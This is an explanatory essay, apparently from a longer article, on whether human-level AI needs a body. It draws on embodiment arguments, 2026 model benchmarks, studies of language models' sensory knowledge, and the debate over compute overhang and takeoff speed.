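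If this is right, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. In the SayCan system, a language model turned requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot to carry out. But nobody trained the model on whether the robot succeeded, so attaching a robot did nothing to ground the model's words.

None of this settles whether a model understands anything, a question Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what their kind of grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. *Understanding AI* (2024) argues that language models understand language in an elementary sense. As of October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the field as deeply divided.

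### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence requires grounding but not a body. They take five established definitions of intelligence and conclude that anything would satisfy all five if it had motivation and could predict, understand cause and effect, and learn from experience. They say that motivation, causal understanding and learning require some connection to an environment, but that the environment can be digital.

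They use "motivation" to mean the ability to rank states of the world and pursue the higher-ranked ones. A program can do this with a goal that a person has set. They explicitly allow that a program could be intelligent even if it didn't care about anything and only followed instructions.

Some people think prediction doesn't require a body or grounding, because language models predict text very well from statistical patterns alone. But predicting how a stack of crates will fall is a different task from predicting the next word in a description of the fall, though a model can learn some physics from images and video.

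Causal understanding is harder to separate from the physical world. Ma and Narayanan think an agent can gain it only by acting and observing the results. A program can do that by editing a file and running it, but this teaches it about files, not chemical reactions. To do a chemist's desk work, it would also have to learn from other people's experiments, as chemists mostly do, or ask somebody to carry out new ones.

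Learning from experience requires a way to tell good results from bad and a way to find better ones. Programs without bodies have become superhuman at chess and Go by trial and error. But a computer can play millions of games and score each one as soon as it ends. Learning to manage a hospital this way would be much slower, because the results of a decision may take years to appear and the manager cannot try it a million times.

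To show what such an intelligence might look like, Ma and Narayanan imagine that their internet-browsing program has to earn a set amount of money by a deadline. It could sell code fixes and small programs. Because the program has no body, a cooperative person would transfer money for it and get it past websites that block bots, acting only on its instructions.

They concede that AI will "likely arise *first* from embodiment", because it is difficult to build a digital environment as rich and consistent as the real world. They also accept that physical experience might be the only practical way to acquire an intuition for how objects behave, but say that intelligence doesn't require this intuition. That is easier to defend under their definition of intelligence than for human-level AI, which has to do nearly all cognitive work. An architect's desk work, for example, involves a lot of reasoning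 about physical objects. Their prediction that embodiment will likely produce AI first can be tested against the record of actual systems.

### Physical work and the meaning of "general"

Giuseppe Paolo and colleagues made a stronger case for bodies in a 2024 position paper, which presents embodied AI as the next fundamental step towards AGI. They contrast language models, which learn from a fixed collection of data, with agents that perceive, act, remember and keep learning. This is a reasonable criticism of a model that only answers questions and gets no feedback on whether its answers worked. But a software agent can also act, see the results and record them, so the criticism doesn't show that the agent needs arms or legs.

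A simpler argument is that people can cook, fix pipes and care for patients, so an AI that can do none of these things is not "generally" intelligent. This doesn't count against human-level AI in the sense used here, which covers only cognitive work. The limitation still matters, because an AI that can do only desk work could design a chip factory but would need people or machines to build it.

Even then, an AI could do physical work without a human-like body. One program, running on a computer in another city, might control a crane in the morning and a surgical robot in the afternoon, much as Turing imagined. A human-like shape would be useful for climbing stairs and handling tools made for people, but machines such as dishwashers do physical work without one.

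### What each argument would require

The arguments differ in what an AI would need if they were correct, and in whether they imply that an AI without it would do worse work.

| Argument | What the AI would need | Would it do worse cognitive work without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus on know-how | A body and upbringing roughly like ours | Yes |
| Brooks on perception and action | A physical body of some kind | Yes |
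| Damasio, and Maturana and Varela, on life | A life to maintain, or perhaps something similar in a simulation | Possibly, if it lacked motivation |
| Harnad on symbols | Senses | Unclear, since the argument concerns meaning |
| Bender and Koller's octopus | Contact with what people are talking about | They predicted so, but models often answer such questions plausibly |
| Searle's Chinese room | Something more than a program | No, since the answers are good by assumption |
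| Ma and Narayanan on grounding | An environment that responds to it, which can be digital | Yes |
| The definition of "general" | Control of machines that can do physical work | No, since only physical work is at issue |

Only Dreyfus's argument would show that human-level AI needs a human-like body, and it assumes that programmers must write down what people know. Brooks's argument would still matter for takeoff, because every copy would need a physical body. Someone who accepts Searle's argument can believe that no program will ever understand anything and still expect a million copies of one to do the work of a million lawyers.

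## What have AI systems without bodies been able to do?

The most capable AI systems of late 2026 have no bodies. They learned mostly from text and images, and they act by writing, running code and operating ordinary computer programs. The systems closest to human level so far are software, although Ma and Narayanan expected AI to arise first from embodiment.

### Mathematics, computer work and paid jobs

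Turing listed mathematics as a subject for a machine without a body, and such systems have gone furthest in it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room one needs to turn a needle around. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

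OpenAI released another computer-checked proof that month, showing that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts, including Douglas and Gross, accepted the proof in November in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, but objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it relies on. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, came out in November too.

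Mathematics is a favourable test for a system without a body, because everything the system needs can be written down and a computer can check the answer. Office work is messier. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can carry out tasks in ordinary computer programs. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes. Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover by acting and watching what happens. Ma and Narayanan thought a model could learn this way in a digital environment.

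AI systems score much lower when a paying client would have to accept the result. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on the Remote Labor Index, a test of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. According to The Decoder, the index has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth a combined $144,000. Human evaluators compare each result with what a paid professional delivered. Anthropic's Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of the projects, up from 2.5% for the best system eight months earlier.

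Many of these projects involve shapes and spaces, so experience handling objects might help with some of them. But the systems' success rate rose sixfold in eight months, even though none of them had a body.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI set an even higher standard. It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Measured against that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. But two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

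In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Hands or a sense of touch seem unlikely to have prevented any of this. A follower of Dreyfus could answer that people acquire good judgement by growing up in a human body among other people. If so, the models' judgement should stay poor as their other abilities improve, which people can check over the next few years. No public model yet does nearly all cognitive work as well as a skilled person, so software without a body has not reached human level.

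### Places, colours and the feel of words

Test scores are weak evidence of what a model has learned about the physical world, because a model could answer questions about Paris from memorised phrases without having anything like a map. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for such a map inside Llama-2, a family of language models trained on text.

Researchers gave language models nearly 40,000 names of places around the world, one at a time, and recorded the numbers each name produced inside the model. They then fitted a simple formula, called a linear probe, that turns those numbers into a latitude and a longitude, using some of the places to fit it and others to test it. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average location, the probe scored 0.91 for the largest model. It scored 0.86 for places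 in the United States but only 0.36 for places in New York City, many of which are obscure. A similar probe scored 0.84 at predicting when historical figures had died.

Some of this geographic information might have come from the probe rather than the model. If the model recorded only which country each place is in, the probe could still score fairly well by learning where each country lies and putting every place at its country's centre. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out whole countries when they fitted the probe. Their measure of error, on which random guessing gives 0.5, rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong spot. So the model seems to have a rough map, though the probe has to learn how to convert it into real coordinates.

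This is good evidence that text can teach a system how places are arranged. It is weaker evidence that learning about space doesn't require a body, because people also learn where Mongolia is from maps or reading rather than by going there.

Colour is a harder test because people do learn it through their senses. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked GPT models to rate how similar two colours were. The models received each colour as a code, such as #FF0000 for red, along with three example ratings. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with human ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Its ratings also reproduced the colour wheel, with red next to orange and purple. The codes help somewhat because they list the amounts of red, green and blue in each colour.

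The same study covered sounds and tastes. GPT-4 reached 0.92 for musical pitch, and the models rated notes an octave apart as especially similar, as Western listeners do. The best results were much lower for taste (0.54) and for the sounds of different instruments (0.42).

In a much broader comparison, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' ratings of about 4,400 words on 18 scales with those of thousands of people. Seven scales were not directly about the senses, such as how exciting a word is. Six were about the senses, such as how much one experiences a flower by smelling it. Five were about movement, such as how much one experiences a flower by moving the torso.

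For each model and scale, the researchers tested whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agree with each other. They found no sign of lower agreement in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensory scales, but in only 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. All six of those sensory and movement cases came from GPT-4, including one for touch, a sense it lacks.

### Do pictures help?

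GPT-4 and Google's Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM learned from text alone. Xu and colleagues found that the models trained on images agreed with people more, particularly on scales related to vision. A scale's relation to vision explained about 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and about 26% from PaLM to Gemini. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), the correlation with people on the visual scale rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4, while the correlation for foot and leg actions rose only from 0.38 to 0.58.

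Training on images may not fully explain GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, because the two models differ in many other ways. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved about as much on pitch as on colour, and it is very unlikely to have learned about pitch from images. They thought richer training on text was the more likely cause.

Testing a text model before and after adding images is a fairer comparison. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with four pairs of models in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*. They asked 1,400 questions that people can answer by imagining the situation, such as whether frying fish is louder than steaming it, or which way the opening of a 7 faces after a rotation. Adding images raised the score by only 2.3 percentage points on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of all the models they tested, scored 69%, while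 people scored 86%. Most models did worse on questions about sight than on questions about the other senses, largely because they struggled with shapes and positions.

Those models are now old. In October 2026, *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) gave leading models that accept images a standard test of colour vision, in which the viewer puts 15 coloured caps in order of hue. All of them ordered the caps as a person with normal colour vision would.

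More human testimony can also close much of the gap. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, gave GPT-4o-mini extra training on people's ratings of how strongly they experience various words through each sense and body part. On other words, the correlation between the model's pattern of similarities among words and the human pattern rose from 0.19 to 0.72. A model trained only on Dutch ratings of the senses also improved on English words, and even on movement, which its training had not covered. The model still had no body, so something else must have caused some of the earlier gap, although the new information came from people reporting what their own bodies feel.

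*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) still found a large gap between models and people on a different kind of test. It asked 21 models to list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice", sorted the answers into categories such as emotions, social situations and word associations, and compared the mix for each word with that in people's answers. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.38, whereas two groups of people would correlate above 0.9. The models listed more word associations and fewer emotions and inner states than people did, and larger models were not reliably better. When the study asked models to rate words directly on scales of this kind, however, the best came within about 0.1 of the human level.

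So the models have much of this knowledge, but when they answer freely, they don't use it as people do. This matters a lot to psychologists who want to use a language model as a stand-in for a person, but less for whether a model can do a person's job. For example, a lawyer can still win a case if the word "justice" makes them think of statutes instead of anger.

### People who have never seen

*Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, explains that many people blind from birth know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours form a circle. The National Eye Institute (2021), a US government research body, described a study in which blind and sighted people understood equally well that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. This research does not support the philosopher John Locke's view that a blind person could learn that marigolds are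 yellow but might think "yellow" described their texture.

Blind children also use words such as "look" and "see" appropriately from an early age, and they learn grammar on the same schedule as sighted children. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) mentions a narrow exception, which is that blind children know fewer words for things people can see but never touch, such as the moon.

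Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested how detailed blind people's knowledge of animals' appearance is. They asked 20 adults who had been blind from birth to sort 30 animals, named on Braille cards, by shape, by skin texture and by colour. Sighted people did the same with printed cards. The two groups' sortings had a correlation of 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people put polar bears, sheep and swans together because they are white, while the blind participants formed no such groups.

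Blind people did worst on colour, although sighted people found it the easiest of the three to put into words. If blind people learned about appearance by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on it. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly work out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings, but not that its breast is red.

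Language models may learn about appearance in a similar way, since text contains a lot of information about kinds of things. Kim and colleagues also cite a study in which blind people who could correctly say that bananas are yellow were still less likely than sighted people to use colour when judging how similar objects were. They had the knowledge but used it less, like the models that rated words well but listed few emotions.

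These cases show that vision isn't essential to full human intelligence. But like Helen Keller's case, they can't show that a body is unnecessary, because every blind person has one. Yang and colleagues make the same point about comparing blind people with language models. Blind people also have brains that evolved in animals with bodies, and those brains adapt to blindness. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes how, in people born blind, the region at the back of the brain that normally handles vision responds to language, which may help them understand complicated sentences.

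No decisive test of whether intelligence requires a body can be run on humans, because no person has ever grown up without one. Language models are closer to that case than any person could be, so their performance is better evidence on the question, even though their minds, if they have any, are much less like ours.

### Robots and models that learn from video

Systems with bodies have a weaker record. In June 2025, Meta published V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then on about 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. It could control arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, and it picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place in 65% to 80% of attempts. That was good for a robot, but a small child can do it more reliably. A month later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved enough International Mathematical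 Olympiad problems to earn a gold medal.

The contrast fits Moravec's paradox and counts against Brooks's expectation that intelligence would grow out of moving and sensing. One likely reason for it is that people have written an enormous amount of text but recorded much less data on what robots sense and do. If so, the performance of robots so far is stronger evidence about the available data than about the value of a body.

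Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the success of language models is misleading. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes why he considers large language models a dead end and why he left Meta to build "world models" at a new company, AMI. A world model predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions. A robot with a good one could foresee that pulling the bottom book from a pile will topple it. At a conference in September 2026, LeCun argued that AI cannot master the physical world through language alone (Leiphone, *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*).

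LeCun's method, which also gave V-JEPA 2 its name, hides part of a video and trains the model to predict the missing part. The model converts the visible and hidden parts into shorter summaries and learns to predict one summary from the other, instead of predicting every pixel. In a video of a car driving past a tree, the summary can keep the car's predictable path and leave out the unpredictable fluttering of each leaf. AMI has $1.03 billion to develop this approach, but Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) also describes research by LeCun's associates, released in late May 2026, in which current models were still brittle.

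The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who co-founded World Labs, argued in her November 2025 essay *From Words to Worlds* that AI lacks spatial intelligence, the ability to understand and act in three-dimensional space. She wrote that models that accept images rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation and size. She called for world models that can generate consistent three-dimensional scenes, take in images and actions as well as text, and predict the results of actions. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes how other researchers had moved in the same direction by June 2026.

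The results in mathematics that autumn make it hard to defend calling language models in general a "dead end". LeCun and Li have a stronger case about physical tasks. Yang and colleagues' models also did badly on shapes and positions, and robots remain far worse than people at handling everyday objects.

Even if LeCun and Li are right, AI would not need a human-like body. They want systems to learn from video, space and action, but a fixed camera can supply the video, and the actions can take place in a simulated world or through robot arms. However, if human-level AI needs a good world model that nobody yet knows how to build, it will arrive later than the progress of language models suggests.

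### Learning from people who have bodies

Language models may still depend on bodies, because the people who wrote their training text had them. For example, people wrote that ice is slippery after slipping on it. Harnad thinks regularities in language may be helping ChatGPT. If people's bodies also helped shape those regularities, a model that learns from text gets some of the benefits of having a body.

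The experiments on word ratings fit this idea. Models do worst on movement, and Xu and colleagues suggest as one possible explanation that people seldom describe their movements in words. They also cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. A child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of that, while also seeing, touching and moving. A body may therefore make learning far more efficient, even if a system with enough text can do without one.

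Researchers could test how much AI models depend on knowledge from people with bodies by training a system on nothing that people wrote or recorded. Programs that learned chess and Go from only the rules, by playing against themselves, come close to this test, but they can only play those games. No general system has learned this way, so the evidence doesn't show whether intelligence could develop in a world where nobody had ever had a body.

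The argument about takeoff doesn't depend on that, because the text already exists. A medical student relies on dissections that anatomists did centuries ago but doesn't have to repeat them all. Similarly, a million copies of a model can use what people learned by slipping on ice without needing bodies themselves.

However, a model can learn from others only what somebody has recorded. Some of the work that today's models do badly may require tacit knowledge or the results of new experiments. Developers might need sensors or robots to collect this information, but only to train one model, which they could then copy.

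## Why would an early first run lead to a slower takeoff than a late one?

If human-level software first runs late, there will probably be enough compute to run many copies at once. Shulman and Sandberg reached this conclusion by examining an older argument that cheap computers would soon lead to human-level AI.

### The hardware argument

Shulman and Sandberg found versions of the older argument in the work of Moravec, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff and the writer Vernor Vinge. Its premises are that inexpensive computers will have more processing power than a human brain within several decades, and that somebody will probably write the software for human-level AI within two decades after that. If so, human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. Sandberg's blog post, *Why early singularities are softer*, gives a looser version in which cheap processors as powerful as a brain arrive by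 about 2040, human-level AI follows within 30 years, and an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly makes AI more intelligent, has begun by 2070.

The price of hardware matters to this argument. In *When will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected affordable machines to match the brain by the 2020s. The best supercomputers of 1998 were already approaching his estimate of the brain's computing power, but they cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec asked why anyone would use such a rare machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available cheaply. He thought AI research would have to wait for cheaper computing power.

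The extra step to an intelligence explosion goes back at least to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpassed people at every intellectual task. Vinge's 1993 essay *The coming technological singularity* quotes Good's argument that such a machine could design even better machines, because designing machines is an intellectual task.

Sandberg found the premise about hardware "pretty plausible". He was a little less confident about the intelligence explosion, but noted that people could copy a skilled AI and run it fast, and that humans did not evolve to be good at AI research. Critics such as Jaron Lanier, Douglas Hofstadter and Chalmers usually attack the remaining premise, that good hardware will lead to good software. People can have a fast computer without knowing what program to run on it. If engineers in 1950 had received a modern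 data centre, they still would not have known how to make it translate French.

This objection suggests that human-level AI is further away. Shulman and Sandberg pointed out that, less reassuringly, computers would keep improving while researchers looked for the software.

### Waiting for hardware or for software

If AI is limited by hardware, researchers will know roughly what program to write before they have a computer that can run it. They will probably build the first human-level system as soon as they can barely afford the hardware, on a future equivalent of the largest supercomputer or Google's servers, leaving little compute for a second copy. The number of copies can then grow only as fast as the supply of hardware, so Sandberg expected the intelligence explosion to start at about the pace of Moore's law.

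If AI is software-limited, computers become powerful enough to run it before anyone knows how to write the program. Sandberg suggested that this could last a long time because researchers may have to finish one experiment before they can design the next. The necessary ideas may also be rare. He doubted that 10,000 people working for one year could beat 1,000 people working for ten. When somebody finds the program, there is far more compute than one copy needs, so many copies can start immediately.

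Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gradual takeoff, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. He thought it was hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that was both late and smooth. He called the argument "pretty general" and "maybe not too deep".

Sandberg was more worried about a late first run. After decades of disappointing results, most people would be unprepared for a sudden success. There would be little time to make the systems safe, and whoever was ahead would be tempted to cut corners to stay there. He suggested setting up institutions in advance to limit an arms race, or even slowing Moore's law, though he doubted anybody would want to.

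"Late" here means late compared with the hardware, whatever the calendar date. Someone could coherently expect a gradual takeoff in 2090 if they thought that human-level AI needed more compute than anyone could afford before then, or that computers would stop improving soon after reaching the required level. Sandberg's claim applies to people who expect a long wait for software while computers keep getting cheaper.

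### How many systems could run at once?

A simple formula shows how large the difference could be. Let *H* be the date when a project can first afford enough compute to run one human-level system, and let *S* be the date when somebody finds the software. The first run, *F*, happens on whichever date is later. If the compute requirement stays the same and affordable compute doubles every *D* years, the number of systems that can run at once on that date is

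*N* = 2^((*F* − *H*)/*D*).

Once there is enough compute to run one system, the number that can run doubles each time compute doubles. Suppose compute reaches that point in 2030 but the software isn't ready until 2040. If compute doubles every two years, it doubles five times in between, so 32 systems can run. If it doubles every six months, it doubles 20 times, and about a million can run. If the software is ready by 2030, the first run happens that year and only one system can run, however fast compute is growing.

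| Delay between hardware and software | Compute doubles every 2 years | Compute doubles every year | Compute doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 years | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 years | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 10 years | 32 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

The growth rate of compute matters as much as the delay. A four-year wait with compute doubling every six months allows eight times as many systems as a ten-year wait with compute doubling every two years.

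A late first run makes AI arrive more suddenly, but it doesn't increase the total amount of AI. If the software is ready in 2030 and the number of systems that can run doubles every two years, one system can run in 2030, two in 2032 and 32 in 2040. People then have ten years to get used to them. If the software isn't ready until 2040, 32 systems can still run that year, but they all appear at once. AI would probably be further ahead in 2040 with the earlier start, because AI systems would have spent ten years helping to improve it.

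The formula is hard to use for forecasting because nobody knows *H*. Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power is 1,000 times lower than Bostrom's, a difference of about ten doublings. If compute doubles every two years, their values of *H* are 20 years apart. Two people who expected the software to arrive on the same day, after both values of *H*, could therefore disagree by a factor of 1,000 about how many copies could run.

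The formula also assumes that the project's budget doesn't jump. *Superintelligence 6* summarises Bostrom's 2014 book as suggesting that a project might expand by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware, and that reaching human level would attract investment. Suppose a company can afford to run one system in January and, after demonstrating it, raises enough money to buy 32 times as much compute by December. It can then run as many copies as it could have after the ten-year delay. The company may have to outbid customers who are already using those chips, but the possibility of such a jump in budget is still a serious weakness in the claim that an early takeoff must be gradual.

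Another problem for that claim is that trained systems usually need far more compute to train than to run. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) estimates that OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 GPUs, and that one copy could run on about eight. If a model like this were the first human-level system, its developer could run about 1,250 copies on the training machines as soon as training ended, even if it had trained the model on the first day anyone could afford to. The reader adds that a model three times as large would take nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run, so the number of copies increases with the size of the model.

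An early first run of a trained system would therefore have spare compute, but a late one would have more. In the same example, waiting another ten years with a two-year doubling time would raise the number of copies from 1,250 to 40,000.

### More copies, faster copies or a larger system

The owner of a human-level system can use extra compute to run more copies of it, run it faster or make it think more powerfully. Sandberg treated the system's effective intelligence as proportional to the amount of fast hardware it has, whichever way the hardware is used. This is a simplification, since the three uses help with different things.

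With 32 times the compute needed to run an AI, an accounting firm could run 32 copies and work for 32 clients at once. It could instead try to run one copy 32 times as fast, finishing a month's work in about a day. The single fast copy would be better for a long mathematical proof where each step depends on the one before, because 32 copies cannot easily divide it up. But extra chips do not always make a program faster, because some of its steps have to happen in order and the chips need time to exchange data.

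Some programs can use extra compute to produce better answers. The LessWrong wiki's entry on computing overhang gives the example of chess programs that search more moves ahead. Enlarging a neural network usually takes longer, because the developer has to train the larger version. So in the first few weeks, running more copies would probably be the easiest way to use surplus compute.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, imagined AIs that soon outnumbered humans and might also run thousands or millions of times faster. With a fixed stock of chips, running each system faster means running fewer of them. Chips that can run a million systems at human speed can run at most 1,000 systems at 1,000 times human speed. How much greater numbers or higher speed would accelerate AI research is a separate question.

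### What if the requirement falls gradually?

The formula treats the compute requirement as fixed, but the requirement falls as software improves. The 2010 argument in effect assumes that no amount of compute is enough until *S*, when the requirement suddenly drops to a level that computers passed long before.

If the compute requirement instead falls steadily while affordable compute rises, the first run happens when the two meet. At that point there is exactly enough compute for one system and no surplus, whether the year is 2030 or 2130.

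For example, suppose the best known software needs 1,024 times as much compute as anyone can afford, a gap of ten doublings. If affordable compute doubles every two years and better software halves the requirement every two years, the gap shrinks by one doubling a year, and the first run happens in ten years, with one system. If better software instead halves the requirement only every ten years, the gap shrinks by 0.6 doublings a year, and the first run happens after about 17 years, still with one system.

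The later takeoff would also start more slowly. If both trends continued unchanged, the number of systems that could run would double every 20 months, compared with every year in the earlier takeoff. So slow, steady progress in software leads to a late and smooth takeoff, the combination Sandberg thought was hard to defend.

A comment on *Superintelligence 6* argues that if hardware is cheap and helpful, and can partly replace good software, developers should already be using a lot of it before they reach human level. A large surplus would mean that they had left a useful resource idle for years. *Superintelligence 27*, another guide from the same reading group, summarises a related point from Bostrom's book that more hardware lets people build AI by brute force, with less understanding. If so, plentiful compute should lead developers to a wasteful human-level program before anybody discovers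 an efficient one. This is a weaker version of the premise that critics of the hardware argument attacked, and it makes a long gap between *H* and *S* less likely.

Bostrom suggested that a new human-level AI could quickly become much more capable by reading the internet. The same comment raises the question of why such a system would not have read most of it already, while learning to read. Language models have since done roughly that. They learned from an enormous amount of online text long before they could do most skilled work, so this resource was not left unused for the first human-level system.

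One reply is that the right algorithm might be completely different from its predecessors. Earlier programs might fail however much hardware they had, while the new one might work at once. But another participant in the discussion points out that anyone who argues this must still explain why progress would be so sudden, and cannot cite surplus hardware as the reason.

Whole brain emulation is probably the best candidate for such a jump, because extra chips can't replace the missing rules for how synapses change. If researchers discovered those rules, an emulation might soon start working properly.

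A sudden breakthrough can produce a surplus of compute, but the surplus is always smaller than the reduction in compute required. Suppose a new algorithm cuts the compute needed to run a human-level system by a factor of 1,000. If the best previous software needed 100 times as much compute as anyone could afford, ten systems can now run. If it needed twice as much, 500 can run. If it needed 5,000 times as much, the new algorithm still needs five times too much, so the first run isn't possible yet. The number of systems can't reach 1,000, because then people could already have afforded one before the breakthrough.

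In the 2010 argument, each decade of waiting multiplies the number of systems by 32 if compute doubles every two years. But if the compute requirement has been falling all along, a longer wait does not by itself produce a larger surplus. The surplus then depends on the size of the last big jump and how close developers already were when it came. A late first run would still be abrupt if the software needed one idea that compute could not replace.

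Large algorithmic gains do not settle which case is more likely. As an example of an overhang, LessWrong cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. But if the algorithms improved evenly over those 15 years, they halved the necessary compute about once a year, and steady halving would leave no surplus. To tell whether there was an overhang, one would have to know whether the improvement came in a few large steps.

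### How "compute overhang" acquired several meanings

Sandberg called the surplus a "hardware overhang" in his 2010 post. In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon called it a "computing overhang." Two years later, Muehlhauser and Bostrom used that phrase in describing a world where Moore's law continued while the algorithms for general intelligence proved "fiendishly difficult" to find. They listed the overhang and self-improvement as two separate reasons why the change could be sudden. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom also concluded in his book that faster hardware progress would probably mean a larger overhang and so a faster intelligence explosion.

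AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term in much the same way, but emphasises that people must be able to divert the hardware to AI. A chip that controls a car's brakes is part of the world's compute, but nobody can readily use it to run an AI. In the opposite situation, the software arrives before the hardware is cheap, so the first powerful AI is very expensive and such systems stay rare for a while.

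Other definitions of an overhang don't require the software to arrive late. Under LessWrong's definition, there is an overhang whenever new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. This could happen without any delay in the software, if somebody found a much better algorithm a month after the first run.

Later, "overhang" also came to refer to training. *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang as how much leading AI companies could quickly increase their systems' abilities if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially through larger training runs. This definition is meant for the debate about whether pausing AI development would cause faster progress afterwards.

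In *Taboo "compute overhang"*, Zach Stein-Perlman complained that researchers used the term with several definitions. When he asked some friends what "hardware overhang" meant, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thought this concept was not useful, because with arbitrarily good methods people could train human-level AI on very little hardware. He suggested that the best single definition would be about how quickly the largest training runs could grow, but that people should probably avoid the term or define it every time. Commenters proposed more definitions, including separate ones for before and after AGI arrives.

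| What "overhang" means | Who uses or reports it | When it can exist |
|---|---|---|
| There is enough compute to run many human-level systems when the software arrives | *Why early singularities are softer*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom, AI Impacts | At the first run |
| Enough hardware for human-level AI already exists | Stein-Perlman's friends | Before the first run |
| New algorithms use existing compute far more efficiently | LessWrong | Whenever somebody finds such an algorithm |
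| Developers could quickly carry out much larger training runs | *Cruxes for overhang*, Stein-Perlman | At any time |
| Somebody could find an algorithm good enough for AGI before training runs reach the largest size attainable soon | A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post | Before AGI |
| AI could improve its own software and get much more intelligence from the compute that built the first AGI | The same commenter | After AGI |
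| Running a model takes much less compute than training it | A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang* | Once a model exists |

The same situation can count as an overhang under one of these definitions but not another. Suppose a company trained its best model, which is still well below human level, on 10,000 chips. It could rent 100,000 chips tomorrow, and each copy of the model needs ten chips to run. The company could quickly use ten times as many chips for training, and it could run 1,000 copies on the original training machines. But there is no overhang yet in Sandberg's sense, because no human-level system has run. From here on, "compute overhang" means Sandberg's version, the compute available at the first run beyond what one human-level system needs.

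## Has AI been held back by hardware or by software?

Both hardware and software have held AI back. Computers have had roughly the brain's processing power for years, so a program as efficient as the brain could already run if anybody knew how to write it. The programs people know how to write need much more compute, and developers train them with nearly as much compute as they can afford.

### When did computers match the brain?

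In 2020, Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy compared several ways of estimating how much compute is needed to match the human brain. He concluded that 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough with the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be needed. His 10^15 figure is ten times Moravec's estimate and a hundredth of Bostrom's.

| Estimate | Operations per second | First supercomputer to pass it | First single AI chip to reach it | Number of "brains" in the world's AI chips, end of 2026 |
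|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | 2005 | 2017 | 400 million |
| Carlsmith | 10^15 | 2008 | 2022 | 40 million |
| Bostrom | 10^17 | 2018 | None yet | 400,000 |

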